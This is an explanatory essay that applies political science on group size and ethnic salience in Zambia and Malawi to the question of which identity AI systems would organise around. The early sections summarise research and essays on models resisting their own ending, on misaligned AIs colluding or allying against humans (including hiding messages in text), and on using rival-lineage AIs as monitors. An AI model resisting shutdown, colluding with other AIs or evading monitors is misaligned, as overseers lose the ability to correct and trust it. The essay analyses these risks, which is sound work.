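# Arena size, minimum winning coalitions and the choice of identity: which line would AI systems organise along?

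## What has to be predicted, and the terms needed

Most people belong to several groups at once, based on town, language, religion, trade and country, but usually only some of these matter in politics. Voters in one country may divide by religion and pay little attention to region, while voters in a neighbouring country with much the same religions and regions do the reverse. One of several explanations in political science is that people organise around whichever group is just large enough to win what they are competing for. This explanation was developed in work on party coalitions and ethnic politics, but it may also apply to AI systems, since each of them also fits several descriptions at once. Anyone who worries about AI systems taking power needs to know which systems would act together.

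Suppose a copy of a language model does the purchasing for a shipping company. Thousands of identical copies may be running at once. The copy also belongs to a model family, the set of versions that its developer has built from one base model. It is a firm's product, and the firm can withdraw it. A government may treat it as a national asset and restrict its use abroad. It is also an AI, as is the rival developer's system that negotiates with it for a supplier. If such systems could take sides in a contest for power, would this one side with its copies, its family, its firm, its country, or AIs in general?

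The word "I" in a language model's output has no settled meaning. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, list five things it might refer to: the weights (the numbers that training sets), the running process, the model family, the goal and the preferences. Deleting one set of weights would end a self that consists of those weights, slightly shrink a self that consists of the family, and leave a self that consists of a goal intact as long as another system pursues that goal. Hao and Ho also found that fine-tuning (a further round of training) on statements of one such self-description made models more likely to resist ending whatever that description identified as the self. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six possibilities from other researchers' experiments: weights, instance, collective, lineage, character, and the system together with its surroundings. Neither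 list includes firms or countries. Other people assign those memberships to a system, and such labels can matter a good deal in politics.

According to a profile in MIT News, when the political scientist Daniel Posner began studying ethnic politics in Zambia in 1993, many residents told him that the Bemba-speaking people were running the government for their own benefit. The people they were complaining about described themselves by tribe, as Bisa, Lunda, Chishunga or Mambwe. Both labels were accurate, since a Bisa official can also be a Bemba-speaker, but the two sides disagreed about which one mattered. Posner calls these "nested identities".

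### The vocabulary

An *identity category* is a label that sorts actors into members and non-members, such as Bisa, Bemba-speaker or Catholic. A *lineage* is an identity category for machines that contains the AI systems descended from the same base model, including their copies and fine-tuned versions. *AI-hood* is the category that contains every AI system and no human.

An actor's *repertoire* is the set of identity categories it could claim, given its attributes. In APSA-CP (2001), the newsletter of the American Political Science Association's comparative politics section, David Laitin and Posner imagine a saleswoman in a Kenyan market with at least four identities in her repertoire. She is Luo to a customer who speaks her mother's language, Kikuyu to a customer in an expensive suit (her father was Kikuyu), Swahili to her neighbour in the market, and Kenyan to an American researcher.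 Some of these identities would be more useful to her than others. For example, Laitin and Posner expect the ethnic Swahili to exclude her from their trade networks.

A *cleavage* is the dividing line between two or more identity categories. Language is a cleavage in Zambia, and Bemba-speaker is one of its categories. *Salience* is the degree to which a cleavage shapes whom people support, trust or oppose. A cleavage can be visible for centuries and have almost no salience. How diverse a country looks also depends on which cleavage is chosen. By Laitin and Posner's figures, the chance that two random Indians belong to different groups is 0.31 if the groups are religions and 0.79 if they are languages.

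The remaining terms describe the contest. An *arena* is the bounded setting, such as a firm, a constituency, a country or the world, in which actors compete for a prize. A *coalition* is a set of actors who pool their votes, force or resources, and the *threshold* is the share of these that a coalition needs to win in its arena. *Spoils* are a divisible prize that everyone wants, so each extra winner reduces the others' shares. Government jobs are spoils, but clean air is not, because one more person breathing it takes nothing from the rest.

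An invented province shows how these fit together. It has 100 voters and 120 government jobs, and a simple majority of 51 votes decides who gets the jobs. Language splits the voters 70 to 30, and religion splits them 55 to 45. If the larger language group wins, its members get about 1.7 jobs each. If the larger religious group wins, its members get about 2.2. Those 55 people can win on their own votes, and each gets more jobs that way, so religion should become the salient cleavage. If the threshold rises to two-thirds, the 55 no longer have enough votes but the 70 do, so language should become salient instead, although nobody's religion or language has changed. The general argument is William Riker's, and it holds only under conditions that this example was built to meet.

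### Three accounts of why a cleavage matters

In the oldest account, the cleavage that matters is the deepest one. Kanchan Chandra, who edited the APSA-CP symposium in which Laitin and Posner wrote, calls this view primordialism and reduces it to two propositions from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz: each person has a single ethnic identity, and that identity is fixed in the present and future. The identity may have come from biology or from some old war, but in the primordialist view it does not change after that. If this view is right, prediction is easy, because once we know people's identities, the answer is the same in every arena.

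According to Chandra, hardly any social scientist would openly defend this view by 2001, but Stephen Van Evera did so in the same issue, with qualifications. He grants that people construct their ethnic identities but denies that they can easily reconstruct them. He argues that mass literacy hardens an identity because writing stores it and spreads it in one common form. Violent conflict also hardens an identity, as does living on land to which the group does not believe it immigrated. He notes that the Hittites, the Picts and the Vandals have vanished, but that it is hard to name a major Eurasian people with mass literacy that has.

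Most of this is compatible with the size argument, which requires only that people who remain Serbs sometimes act on another membership, not that they become Croats. Van Evera also disputes this, because he thinks that in modern times ethnic identity tends to become paramount over clan, region, religion and ideology, and then to stay so. But he calls this a strong tendency with exceptions, which leaves room for a theory of the exceptions.

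Constructivists start from the opposite propositions, that people have several identities and that which one they identify with depends on some cause the theorist has to specify. Chandra sorts the classic works by the cause they name: modernisation, institutions such as the colonial state, the pursuit of patronage, or the efforts of political entrepreneurs. Steven Wilkinson's contribution to APSA-CP gives some evidence that the ranking of identities changes. He sampled newspaper reports from several hundred days in each decade in India and coded the identities behind every strike, procession and riot. Language accounted for 25% of ethnic mobilisation in the 1950s and 2% in the 1990s, while mobilisation by religion and caste rose sharply. These were preliminary counts, and newspapers have their own habits of labelling, but a drop of that size is hard to reconcile with a fixed order of loyalties,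 since Tamil-speakers, for example, still spoke Tamil.

The third account explains an identity's salience by its usefulness for winning. In Chandra's scheme it is a branch of constructivism, since it covers the patronage and entrepreneur variants, but it deserves separate treatment because it can yield a prediction in advance. Wilkinson gives an example from nineteenth-century Ireland, where Episcopalian Tory politicians paid for Orange marches through Catholic neighbourhoods, hoping to provoke a defensive reaction that would drive Methodists and Presbyterians to the Tory party. The resulting riots looked like proof of an ancient Protestant–Catholic hatred, but they also broadened the political category from Episcopalian to Protestant, with Episcopalians still in charge.

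We can measure how useful an identity category is once we specify how large a useful category is. In 2001, Posner and Laitin held that there was no way to know beforehand which ethnic cleavage would become politically important. Posner's *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference* (2004) compared Chewas and Tumbukas, who were allies in Zambia and adversaries in Malawi, and attributed the difference to the groups' sizes relative to each country, which can be known beforehand.

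A primordialist would look inside AI systems for one deep tie, perhaps shared weights or simply being a machine, and would expect it to hold in every contest. Van Evera's remarks on writing don't settle which category that would be, because language models learn from text about Americans, Catholics and trade unionists as well as from the many texts that describe AIs as a people apart. A constructivist would study training, ownership and law, because that is where people attach labels to systems. Someone who thinks identities are chosen for their usefulness would count the members of each category to see which could form a winning coalition. Counting is not enough, though, because a category has to exist, and others have to recognise it, before anyone can win with it.

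### What the answer changes for AI risk

An AI system is misaligned if its goals differ from those its makers meant it to have. Suppose that several firms build powerful misaligned systems whose goals conflict with one another as well as with human interests. If the systems organise by AI-hood, they may unite against humans despite these conflicts, and any plan that relies on one AI to report another would fail when people need it. If they organise by lineage, firm or nation, there will be humans and AIs on each side. This is not obviously safer, since it may include wars between states with such systems in each army, or a firm that seizes power with its own model's help. But it calls for different precautions. If systems organise by lineage, a developer who sets one copy to watch another is asking it to inform on its own side, so a monitor from a rival lineage would be a better choice.

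*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about AI catastrophe, argues bluntly for the united front. It claims that once AIs are smart enough to matter, they "likely collude". It compares them to a city of sociopaths nominally ruled by a few children. The sociopaths' factions fight each other, and the children reward informers from a treasure chest. This works until the sociopaths are able to take the chest.

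*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs could ally without any of the usual routes to collusion. ("AGIs" are AI systems with general abilities at or above the human level.) It lists three such routes: very capable systems may reason so alike that each can predict the others, they may be able to verify one another's values and jointly build a successor that serves them all, and they may hide messages in ordinary text. The paper's alternative is frequent bargaining. Rival colonial powers hated each other more than they hated the people whose land they took, but they still divided the land between them because they negotiated constantly with each other and seldom with the locals. Offers improve with each round of bargaining, and AIs would get through more rounds with each other than with humans because they would communicate much faster.

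The colonial record is more mixed than this suggests. Britain and France fought each other in North America with Indigenous allies on both sides. The argument also leaves open who would be on the winning side. If half of the AI systems could take everything, it is unclear why they would share it with the other half. If one group of AIs could do it together with one government, the winners would include humans and exclude most AIs. A reader who replied to the essay expected a similar split, in which partly aligned AIs would gather around humanity and misaligned ones would form a counter-coalition, much as the Axis formed against the Allies. On that forecast the salient cleavage is alignment itself, which is hard to use as a marker of membership because nobody can yet inspect it reliably.

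Much of the writing on AI conflict skips this question. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a bargaining model with two parties, in which wars start because the parties misjudge each other's strength or cannot make believable promises. It finds both problems especially likely between AIs and humans. Chandra argued in APSA-CP that similar models of ethnic war need to justify the line they draw between groups. These include James Fearon's, in which a minority rebels because the majority cannot credibly promise to protect it. Such models assume that one obvious line divides the population, that everyone knows which side they are on, and that the line existed before the violence. The division between "AI" and "humanity" needs the same justification. The bargaining analysis may be right about what happens once those two sides exist, but someone still has to show that they would form.

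### The steps

The size argument gives a procedure for this, in five steps.

1. Fix the arena and the threshold. Say what the prize is, who can compete for it, and what share of votes, force or resources wins it. In the invented province the move from a majority to two-thirds was enough to reverse the prediction.

2. Find the size needed. For spoils, the candidate is a minimum winning coalition, meaning a winning coalition no larger than it must be.

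3. List the identities on offer and ask who can be kept out. An exclusive category, one that outsiders cannot join or can join only at high cost, protects the winners' shares. If anyone can claim membership after the victory, the category soon stops being the right size.

4. Correct for known failures. Real coalitions often contain members they do not need, for instance because their leaders cannot be sure who will turn up.

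5. Apply the result to AI systems, one arena at a time, and check that each assumption survives the change of actor. Some may not. A lineage can multiply its members in an afternoon by running more copies, and neither the Chewas nor the Tumbukas could do that.

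## The comparison that set the pattern: Chewas and Tumbukas

In 1891 British colonial officials drew the line that now separates Zambia from Malawi, cutting through the lands of both the Chewas and the Tumbukas. People on either side kept the same customs and languages, but the border changed each group's political weight by changing its size relative to the country in which it had to compete. According to *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference*, Chewas make up 28% of Malawi's population and 7% of Zambia's, and Tumbukas make up 12% and 4% respectively.

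The border let Posner distinguish explanations of salience that are usually hard to separate. A primordialist would expect the division between Chewas and Tumbukas to matter about equally in Zambia and Malawi, but under the size argument it should matter more in Malawi. Posner calls the border a natural experiment, meaning that an accident of history placed similar people under different conditions, roughly as random assignment would in a laboratory study.

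### One border and four villages

Posner worked in four villages near the border between Malawi and Zambia, one Chewa village and one Tumbuka village in each country. Comparing villages of the same group across the border keeps the people the same and changes only the country. Comparing all Malawian Chewas with all Zambian Chewas would have mixed officials in the capital with tobacco farmers, so any difference in attitudes might have come from wealth, schooling or distance from a city. Two villages of the same group on either side of the border have much more in common.

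He interviewed 180 people, an average of 45 per village. He asked whether they would refuse to vote for a candidate from the other group, and whether other people would. He also asked whether they would refuse to marry someone from the other group, and whether people frowned on such marriages.

Posner also needed to know whether the cultural difference between Chewas and Tumbukas was the same on both sides of the border, since a sharper quarrel in Malawi might only reflect a wider cultural gap there. He found that the objective differences were identical. The two peoples speak different languages, and the historian Leroy Vail (1989), in *The Creation of Tribalism in Southern Africa*, describes Chewa institutions that set Chewas apart from other Malawians. Chewas trace kinship through the mother's line, and their *nyau* societies held villages together in times of stress and limited the influence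 of both missionaries and headmen.

### What the villagers said

Malawian respondents gave the more hostile answer more often on all four questions.

| Share of respondents who said that | Malawi | Zambia |
|---|---|---|
| other people would not vote for a candidate from the other group | 61% | 21% |
| they themselves would not do so | 45% | 24% |
| they would not marry someone from the other group | 55% | 24% |
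| people frown on such marriages | 38% | 6% |

These are big gaps. If about half of the 180 respondents lived in each country, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 13 or 14 points, and the smallest gap in the table is 21. But that calculation assumes the answers are independent. Ten years later, McCauley and Posner (2014) pointed out in *African Borders as Sources of Natural Experiments* that in studies of this kind a border assigns whole communities to a country, and that neighbours often react to the same conditions in the same way. Forty-five people in one village therefore provide less information than 45 people from 45 villages. The most conservative method, they write, is to compare cluster averages, and four villages yield only four averages.

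On the two voting questions, Malawians expected more prejudice from other people (61%) than they admitted to (45%), while the Zambian answers were nearly the same (21% and 24%). Perhaps Malawians were shy about their own views, in which case 61% is closer to the truth, or perhaps they exaggerated their neighbours' hostility, as people in divided societies often do. If 45% is closer, the Malawian figure is still nearly twice the Zambian one, but more than half of the Malawian respondents did not rule out voting for a candidate from the other group.

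### Explanations that do not depend on size

One possible explanation is that how often the two peoples meet affects how well they get on. Comparing matched villages controls for this fairly well, because Chewa villages on either side of the same stretch of border should be about equally far from the nearest Tumbukas. It controls less well for contact through institutions, which differs between the two countries along with much else. In Zambia both peoples live in Eastern Province, whereas in Malawi most Tumbukas live in the Northern Region and most Chewas in the Central Region, so their officials and party branches have less reason to work together.

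The two countries' electoral rules are too similar to explain such different attitudes. Rules could matter, because a system that rewards small parties gives politicians a reason to organise small groups. But Zambia and Malawi were both ruled by Britain and took over its system, in which each constituency elects one member of parliament and the candidate with the most votes wins. Both also elect a president nationally, and both spent many years under a single legal party before multiparty elections returned, in 1991 in Zambia and in 1994 in Malawi.

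Missionary schooling is a more serious rival explanation, and Vail's history gives it a good deal of support. The Livingstonia Mission educated many Tumbuka-speakers in northern Malawi, and by the 1930s northerners held that they deserved powerful positions because they were better educated than the colony's other peoples. In the Central Region, French-speaking Catholics and Afrikaans-speaking members of the Dutch Reformed Church ran the schools, which gave little weight to English and produced hardly any Chewa intellectuals. So at independence the educated northerners wanted Africans to take over the civil service quickly, while Chewa farmers cared more about crop prices and the freedom to trade. These differences could have led to resentment even if nobody had considered the size of each group.

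The villages hold schooling constant only to the extent that mission influence crossed the border, so the design does not rule out schooling as an explanation. But the timing counts against it. In Vail's account, the Tumbukas had developed an ethnic ideology by the early twentieth century, but the Chewas had not. Their farmers' association in the 1920s described itself as "universal", above tribe. A Chewa ethnic ideology appeared only after 1964, when a Chewa president wanted a loyal following. Schooling can explain why Tumbukas thought well of themselves, but not why Chewas began to organise as Chewas when they did.

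A Malawian or Zambian would probably mention the presidents first. Hastings Kamuzu Banda, who governed Malawi from independence in 1964 until 1994, saw himself as a Chewa and equated being Malawian with being Chewa. Kenneth Kaunda, who governed Zambia from 1964 until 1991, used the slogan "One Zambia, One Nation" and tried to balance the country's regions in his government. Villagers in Malawi might well have learned to see Chewas and Tumbukas as rivals during Banda's thirty years in power. Comparing matched villages across the border cannot rule this out, because the two countries also had different presidents.

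Posner replies that the two styles were themselves products of group size. A Zambian president who favoured Chewas would have pleased 7% of the country and annoyed everyone else, whereas in Malawi the Chewas were numerous enough to be worth favouring. This argument is persuasive about Kaunda but less so about Banda. Chewas were only 28% of Malawi's population, so favouring them still risked annoying most of the country, and another president with the same population might have built on something else. Size may therefore explain why Banda's strategy was available to him without fully explaining why he chose it.

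### Why size would make them allies or adversaries

A Zambian presidential candidate who appeals to Chewas reaches 7% of the country, and one who appeals to Tumbukas reaches 4%. Together the two groups make up only 11%, a small base for a national contest. But both are also Easterners, along with the Nsengas, the Ngonis and others in Eastern Province, and Easterners are just over 20% of Zambia, which is enough to matter. A politician who set Chewas against Tumbukas would break up the only category that makes either group useful in a national contest, and voters who want a share of what the government hands out have the same reason to stick together. So in Zambia the two peoples are allies as Easterners, and they can joke about their differences or ignore them when choosing a president.

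Kaunda's 1991 campaign followed this pattern. Facing rival parties for the first time in almost two decades, he sought support in the east by appealing to people as Easterners. He did not campaign as the candidate of the Chewas or the Tumbukas, and the size of the two groups gave him no reason to.

In Malawi, by contrast, Chewas are 28% of the population, so a leader who secures their support is already a serious contender. Tumbukas are 12%, which is enough to anchor a rival bloc or make them a valuable partner. Neither group needs to join a larger category before others will bargain with it. Leaders therefore appeal to them separately, the two groups compete for the same jobs and funds, and people learn to treat being Chewa or Tumbuka as a sign of whose side someone is on.

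Size explains why each group in Malawi is worth mobilising, but not why the two would be hostile to each other. Chewas and Tumbukas could instead join forces, and together they would be 40% of Malawi, a better start than either has alone. Explaining the hostility requires a further claim, for example that a leader who already has 28% can find partners who demand less in return, or that leaders who compete to represent whole peoples need an opponent. The argument is tighter for Zambia, where the groups' sizes do give Chewas and Tumbukas a reason to cooperate.

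### How Banda enlarged the Chewas

Banda campaigned to raise the Chewas' share above 28%. Vail traces this campaign to the Cabinet Crisis of late 1964, a few months after independence, when young ministers from the north and south challenged Banda, partly because he was slow to give Africans senior civil service posts. None of the ministers who resigned or lost their posts was a Chewa. The government then deposed chiefs in the Northern and Southern Regions and dissolved three of the five district councils in the north and six of the ten in the south. It deposed no chiefs and dissolved no councils in the Central Region, where most Chewas live.

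Banda next tried to increase the number of people who identified as Chewa. In the far south he restored the office of Paramount Chief Lundu, a century after the Makololo had dispossessed the last holder, and told his listeners that "all the people here are, in fact, Chewa, not Mang'anja". The Mang'anja had reason to welcome the restoration, because it came at the expense of the Makololo chiefs, who had enforced the colonial government's hated soil-conservation rules. The Lomwe, whose families had come from Mozambique, had similar grievances against the Yao chiefs who controlled their land. Many Lomwe had spent years passing as Yao, but in the 1966 census large numbers of Lomwe declared themselves Chewa.

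Banda counted the Lomwe as Chewa along with the Mang'anja, the Nyanja and the Chipeta, which made more than half the population Chewa, at least on paper. The official figures may be unreliable. *The Politics of Ethnicity in Malawi's Democratic Transition* (1995) reports a census finding that more than three-quarters of Malawians understood Nyanja, which is nearly another name for the Chewa language. It adds that Vail and his co-author Landeg White thought the government had inflated the language figures to justify a policy it had already chosen, and that there was no later language survey to check either claim against.

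The benefits did not reach everyone who was counted as Chewa. The Central Region's share of development spending rose from 11% in 1967 to 40% in 1972–73, and the government moved the capital there from the south. It also restricted agricultural loans largely to the region's farmers. A Lomwe family in the south that had become Chewa for the census would have seen little of this. In effect, Banda used a wide definition of Chewa to have a majority but distributed benefits by a narrower one, which kept the shares large.

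Neither definition included the Tumbukas. In 1968 Banda ended the official status of their language, which the great majority of people in the Northern Region spoke, and banned it from radio and newspapers. One explanation, based on the size principle, is that he already had a majority on paper and did not need them. Vail instead emphasises Banda's fear that an educated middle class, in which northerners were prominent, might challenge his personal hold on the country. The two motives are compatible, and we cannot tell from the record how much each mattered.

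When Malawians could vote freely, in 1994, southern speakers of Chewa did not vote as Chewas, despite thirty years of official encouragement to identify that way. Voters in the south, where Chewa is the common language, gave 78% of their votes to Bakili Muluzi, a southerner, and helped to remove Banda from office. Turnout in five southern districts with Nyanja, Lomwe, Mang'anja and Sena populations was also 8 to 11 points below the national average, so perhaps some people there were reluctant to take either side.

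Banda's campaign supports the size argument, since a leader whose group made up 28% of the population tried to stretch his category until it passed 50%, but it also makes the argument harder to use. Posner's comparison works because anyone can look up the sizes of the groups before asking about politics, but someone counting Chewas has to decide whether a Mang'anja is one. If politicians can change the answer, group size is partly a result of the contest it was supposed to explain. The failure of 1994 limits this worry, because it suggests that a category people adopt for a census may not govern how they vote.

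### The Lakeshore Tonga

Zambia and Malawi differ in many ways, so Posner added a smaller test inside Malawi. The Lakeshore Tonga (a different people from the Tonga of southern Zambia) live along Lake Malawi on both sides of the line between the Northern and Central Regions, mainly in the districts of Nkhata Bay and Nkhotakota. They share a president, electoral rules and a tribe, but belong to different regions. They are too few to form a useful national bloc. If the size argument is right, they should behave a little like Zambian Chewas and look to a larger category, which in Malawi would be the region.

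Posner asked 30 Lakeshore Tongas to choose between region and tribe. In the two tallies he reports, 46% and 38% chose region, so region did not beat tribe in either. Still, around two in five would side with their region against their own people, when a primordialist would expect hardly anyone to. With a sample this small, one changed answer moves a percentage by more than three points, so the result is suggestive at best.

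The 1994 election gives a rough check, because it shows how people in these districts actually voted. In Nkhata Bay the northern opposition party, Aford, won 85% of the vote. The Tongas of Nkhotakota should have backed Aford too if tribe was decisive, or joined their Chewa neighbours behind Banda's Malawi Congress Party if region was. According to *The Politics of Ethnicity in Malawi's Democratic Transition*, they instead split their votes between two opposition parties. The southern-based United Democratic Front took 38% in the district and Aford 15%, which let Banda's party win with 47%.

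So the regional line separated Tongas in the centre from other Tongas, as Posner's argument implies, but it did not make them loyal members of the centre's coalition. One plausible reason is that they knew it was a Chewa coalition. These district totals include people who are not Tonga, so we can't tell from them how any particular Tonga voted.

### What the numbers leave open

None of the groups in Posner's comparison is a majority, so none can win alone. Chewas are 28% of Malawi's population, and Easterners are just over 20% of Zambia's. In the invented province of 100 voters, size was decisive because the religious group could take power on its own votes. In Malawi and Zambia, size shows only which groups are worth including in a coalition, and someone still has to assemble it. The study therefore does not identify a minimum winning coalition in either country or prove that one forms.

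The study also does not give a cut-off. Tumbukas at 12% of Malawi are large enough to matter and Chewas at 7% of Zambia are not, so any fixed cut-off would fall between those two figures. But there may not be one, since a group of 9% might be useful where the other groups are tiny but not where two large blocs already dominate. Chewas also live in Mozambique, where they are a different share of the population, so adding two villages there would be an obvious way to extend the comparison. Without more cases of this kind, the study supports a ranking (larger groups are more useful) better than any particular number.

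The border raises doubts about how much of the contrast is due to size. McCauley and Posner accept that many African borders divide people more or less at random, but they make an exception for borders that follow rivers and watersheds, because the populations on either side may already have differed when officials drew the line. The 1891 border follows a watershed. They also warn that people move. If Chewas who disliked Tumbukas had tended to settle in Malawi over the past century, the villages would differ for reasons unrelated to national politics. The identical customs on both sides make a large initial difference less likely, but they provide little evidence about who moved later.

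Their larger complaint is that a national border changes many things at once, including institutions, policies, history and the mix of peoples, so the researcher has to use ordinary historical reasoning to argue that one of them is the cause. They cite Posner's own study as an example of how to do that, yet it gets credit for only two of four safeguards in a table scoring border studies. They conclude that the approach can be as good as a well-made comparison of two cases, but often gives weaker evidence of cause than researchers claim. That seems about right for the Chewas and Tumbukas. The comparison is strong evidence against the view that cultural difference alone produces political division, because the cultural difference is the same on both sides of the border. It is weaker evidence that size is what makes the countries diverge.

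National identity is one of the other things in the bundle. *Nationalism and ethnic-based trust* (2016) reports an experiment in a Malawian border region that measured how far people trusted one another. Sharing a nationality predicted trust as strongly as sharing an ethnic group did, and people who identified strongly with the nation did not favour their own ethnic group. The experiment did not repeat Posner's survey, but it suggests another reason Zambian villagers might be relaxed about the line between Chewas and Tumbukas, namely that Kaunda's slogans worked and made them feel more Zambian. A defender of the size argument would have to say that Kaunda promoted the nation because no tribe was large enough. That is possible, but it is a longer chain of reasoning than the contrast between 28% and 7%.

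It is also unclear which cleavage Malawians had in mind. *Regional polarisation in voting pattern*, a study of the 1994 election, argues that region mattered more than ethnicity, and that elites had in effect created three "super ethnic groups", each with its own territory. The voting figures fit this argument, since each region backed its own candidate. The north gave 88% of its vote to Aford's Chakufwa Chihana, the centre gave 64% to Banda, and the south backed Muluzi. Posner asked only about Chewas and Tumbukas, so he could not tell whether a Tumbuka who refused to vote for a Chewa would have refused to vote for anyone from the Central Region.

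This matters less for the general theory than for the details, since a region is also an identity category and can be the right size. But it changes the prediction, because on the regional reading the Tumbukas count as the core of a northern bloc, and the relevant number is the size of that bloc, not their own 12%. The regional blocs also loosened later without any great change in the sizes of the groups, which is awkward for an explanation based on size. Afrobarometer's *A country turning blue?* (2009), a briefing on party support in Malawi, has "the end of regionalism" in its subtitle.

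The marriage result fits the theory least well. Group size could plausibly affect votes, because candidates need enough votes to win and the winners control government jobs. But no one needs a coalition of a given size to marry a neighbour. Yet the gap between the countries was wide here too, at 55% against 24%, and the share who said that people frowned on such marriages was six times higher in Malawi. Posner tentatively suggests that political rivalry spills over into the rest of life. That may well be right, since a family could hesitate to marry into what it regards as the other side. But cooler personal relations could also make people unwilling to vote across group lines, and a survey taken at one moment cannot show which came first.

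The best test of the theory would have been in a smaller arena. Chewas and Tumbukas are minor groups in Zambia as a whole, but in a local contest in the east, where the prize is a council or a district's share of public money, each could be a large part of the electorate. If a group's size decides how much its identity matters in politics, a Zambian villager who ignores the difference when choosing a president should care about it when choosing a councillor. This comparison would change only the arena, holding the person, the country and the president constant. Posner included a question meant to test this, but it did not work, so the study has evidence about only one arena in each country.

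## Fixing the arena and the threshold for winning

Chewas make up 7% of Zambia's population but roughly 60% of the people in Chipangali, a parliamentary constituency in Eastern Province. So we can't say whether being Chewa will matter in an election until we know which election it is. Fixing the arena means specifying the prize, the competitors, the boundary and the share of votes needed to win, and changing any of these can change the prediction.

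Zambia is a good test of this because its government has changed the arena twice. The law allowed only one party from 1973 until 1991, and several before and since. In *Institutions and Ethnic Politics in Africa*, Posner (2005) argues that each change moved the contest that mattered, from the nation to the constituency and back, and that the identity people acted on changed with it. The book provides the comparison between a large and a small arena that his village survey lacked.

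### Naming the prize

Even "government jobs" can be too vague a description of the prize. Posner counted cabinet seats in every odd year from 1965 to 1999 and found that Bemba-speakers held 35% of them on average, slightly less than their share of the population (about 38% in the 1990 census). But they held 55% of the six posts that people usually had in mind when they complained that Bembas ran the government: president, vice-president, and the ministers of defence, home affairs, foreign affairs and finance.

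Members of the Bemba tribe, a minority of Bemba-speakers, could truthfully reply that they made up 16% of the population but held 11% of cabinet posts. So the two sides disagreed about both which jobs counted and who was a Bemba.

### The choice between tribe and language

In Posner's model, each person has two identities, such as a tribe and a language group, but can act on only one at a time. Posner assumes that people choose whichever identity brings them more resources, and that everyone knows how large each group is. The candidate with the most votes wins (plurality rule) and shares the spoils equally among members of his own group only. Alliances between groups can't form under these assumptions, because nobody would vote for a leader who would give them nothing.

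The people who belong to both the largest tribe and the largest language group are the pivot, and Posner labels them *w*. He labels the other members of the largest tribe *x*, the other members of the largest language group *y*, and everyone else *z*. If politics divides by tribe, the winners number *w* + *x*, and if it divides by language, they number *w* + *y*. The pivot wins either way but gets a bigger share when there are fewer winners, so it prefers tribe when *x* is smaller than *y*.

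This preference matters only if the smaller coalition can win. That coalition fails if *y* alone, or some group within *z*, outnumbers *w* + *x*. People in *z* lose whichever coalition the pivot chooses, so their best hope is to persuade others that politics is about a different cleavage.

For Zambia as a whole, *w* is the Bemba tribe, at 16%. *x* is empty because members of the tribe speak Bemba, and *y* is the other Bemba-speakers, at about 22%. The pivot would rather share the spoils among 16% of the country than among 38%, but 16% isn't enough to win. The other Bemba-speakers outnumber the tribe, and so do Nyanja-speakers. Just over 30% of Zambians used Nyanja in 1990 (Posner 2003, *The Colonial Origins of Ethnic Cleavages*). So the Bemba tribe has to ally with the other Bemba-speakers, and national politics divides by language.

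The book also states that Tonga-speakers and Lozi-speakers outnumber the Bemba tribe, but the 1990 figures for language use put them at only about 12% and just under 10%. The discrepancy doesn't affect the result, because one larger rival is enough to defeat a tribal strategy.

By the same reasoning, politics in Chipangali should divide by tribe instead. An appeal to Nyanja-speakers would include nearly everyone, so the winners would have almost nobody to exclude. Chewas, at 60%, can win on their own and leave the Ngonis, who are about 30%, with nothing. More than 80% of Zambia's constituencies are rural, and in almost all of them, as in Chipangali, people share a language but belong to several tribes. In the towns, where migrants from many tribes live together and usually speak more than one of the main languages, language should matter at both levels.

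### How a ban on parties moved the arena

Zambians voted for a president and a member of parliament under both one-party and multi-party rule, and the country's borders did not change. But in a one-party election, the ruling party's Central Committee chose the only presidential candidate, and voters could only vote yes or no. The only real contest was for the local parliamentary seat. All the candidates for that seat had the same party label, so voters compared them as individuals and used a candidate's tribe as a clue to which villages would benefit.

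Once several parties could compete, the presidency was open, so even elections for local seats became part of a national contest and party labels mattered a great deal. Voters judged a parliamentary candidate largely by the party, and the party by the language group of its leader. In a 1993 by-election in Malole, a Bemba area, the ruling party campaigned against Emmanuel Kasonde, who was related to the Bemba paramount chief but had joined a party with mostly Lozi-speaking leaders. The ruling party's supporters sang that Kasonde had sold the Bembas to the Lozi. His party made him an outsider even though no one could question his tribe.

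Campaign themes changed with the party system. The Barotseland Agreement of 1964, which promised to preserve some of Western Province's autonomy, appealed to all Lozi-speakers. Opposition candidates used it in 1968, and politicians took it up again in the 1990s, when even Kaunda, who had refused to honour it for 27 years, promised to restore it. A former member of parliament told Posner that it "simply was not an issue until 1991". The Lozi royal establishment had wanted the agreement back all along, but almost everyone in a western rural constituency spoke Lozi, so under one-party rule the issue could not help one local candidate against another.

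Sinazongwe, a constituency in Southern Province, shows how local the divisions could become. In 1968 politicians there rallied Tonga-speakers against the Bembas. In 1973 all three candidates shared a tribe and a language, and voters divided by which of three chiefs' areas each candidate came from.

### What the candidates did

Posner admits that evidence about campaign appeals is patchy, since Zambian politicians prefer to make ethnic appeals where reporters can't hear them. So he also tested the model on where candidates chose to stand, using the tribal backgrounds of more than 2,200 candidates. If tribe decides one-party elections, candidates should stand where their own tribe is the largest. In multi-party elections their tribe's local size should matter less, because voters choose mainly by party label.

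| Rural constituencies | 1968 (multi-party) | 1973–88 (one-party) | 1996 (multi-party) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the dominant tribe, in two-candidate races | 61% | 86% | 75% |
| Unopposed candidates from another tribe | 20 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Constituencies with no candidate from the dominant tribe | 37% | 7% | 12% |

The change after 1968 is large on every measure, and candidates moved in the direction the model predicts. Half of the 1973 candidates who had also stood in 1968 had switched constituency, and 83% of those who switched went from a place where their tribe was not dominant to one where it was. Nineteen candidates moved in that direction for every one who moved the other way. Officials had redrawn the constituencies, which forced some candidates to move, but that doesn't explain why most moved in the same direction.

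The evidence from the return to multi-party elections is less convincing. Posner reports that the multi-party and one-party averages differ by more than chance would produce, but most of the gap comes from 1968. The 75% for 1996 represents 15 candidates out of 20, and two more from dominant tribes would have brought it level with the one-party elections. The 1968 figure was also low for a particular reason. Mainza Chona, later vice-president, told Posner that the ruling party had deliberately placed some well-known politicians outside their home areas to promote national feeling. Posner suggests that candidates in 1996 were still following habits learned under one-party rule. This may be true, but it means that both multi-party elections in the table need a special explanation.

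Posner leaves out the 1991 election, when most voters wanted to remove Kaunda, and says that including it would have strengthened his results. This seems to be wrong for the two-candidate test, since 84% of candidates in 1991 belonged to the dominant tribe, the same share as in 1973. He makes good use of 1991 in the study of candidates' movements, where almost equal numbers moved to and from their home areas.

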